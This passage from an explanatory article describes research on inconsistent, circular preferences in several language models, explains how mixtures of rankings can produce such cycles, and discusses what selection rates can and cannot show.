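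Some choices went in circles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random variation around a single ranking can produce a few circles, so the study used a stricter condition. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single ranking with independent noise implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule more than chance would explain on all four tasks, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

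A mixture of rankings can explain such circles. Imagine that a model uses one of three rankings, each a third of the time:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B in rankings 1 and 3, B beats C in 1 and 2, and C beats A in 2 and 3. The winner of each pair wins two thirds of the time, although every individual ranking is consistent. The same thing can happen when people with different views vote.

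Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own weight and rate of random choices, and used it to predict the results for pairs they had left out. In most cases, the mixture predicted these at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put essentially all the weight on one ranking. For Gemma 4 31B, it used only one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. Since the earlier test had rejected a single ranking in every combination, some of the inconsistency must come from something other than a mixture of rankings. The researchers acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like several rankings.

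A ranking also does not have to represent a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ranking. City populations are a matter of fact, so this difference reflects inconsistency about Denver's population rather than different values.

### What a selection rate can still mean

A selection rate can be accurate even when a model's answers are inconsistent. If a model picks NumPy over plain Python in 67% of samples, it will probably pick NumPy at a similar rate when a user asks the same question in the same way. But it is a mistake to treat the 67% as a measure of how much the model favours NumPy in general.

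In the example with three rankings, the model picks A over B 67% of the time and C over A 67% of the time. When offered all three, it picks each a third of the time. A researcher who tested only A against B would report a preference for A, one who tested only A against C would report a preference for C, and one who offered all three would find no preference. Each would be right about the options they tested, so a claim about a preference has to name the alternatives.

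The format should match the intended use. For software that screens each applicant separately, the yes-or-no rates are the relevant measure, even if the model would favour one group in a direct comparison. If an employer has one vacancy and asks the model to pick from a shortlist, the direct comparison is the relevant measure, and it also matters whether the model may call a tie.

A rate also can't show how the choices are distributed over a user's work. A model might choose between NumPy and plain Python afresh at every step, or it might settle on one for a whole conversation. Either could produce 67% across separate sessions, but the first would give a user a mixture of styles and the second a consistent program. Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assumes a fresh draw for every comparison. Asking for several related choices in each of many sessions would show whether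 choices within a session tend to match.
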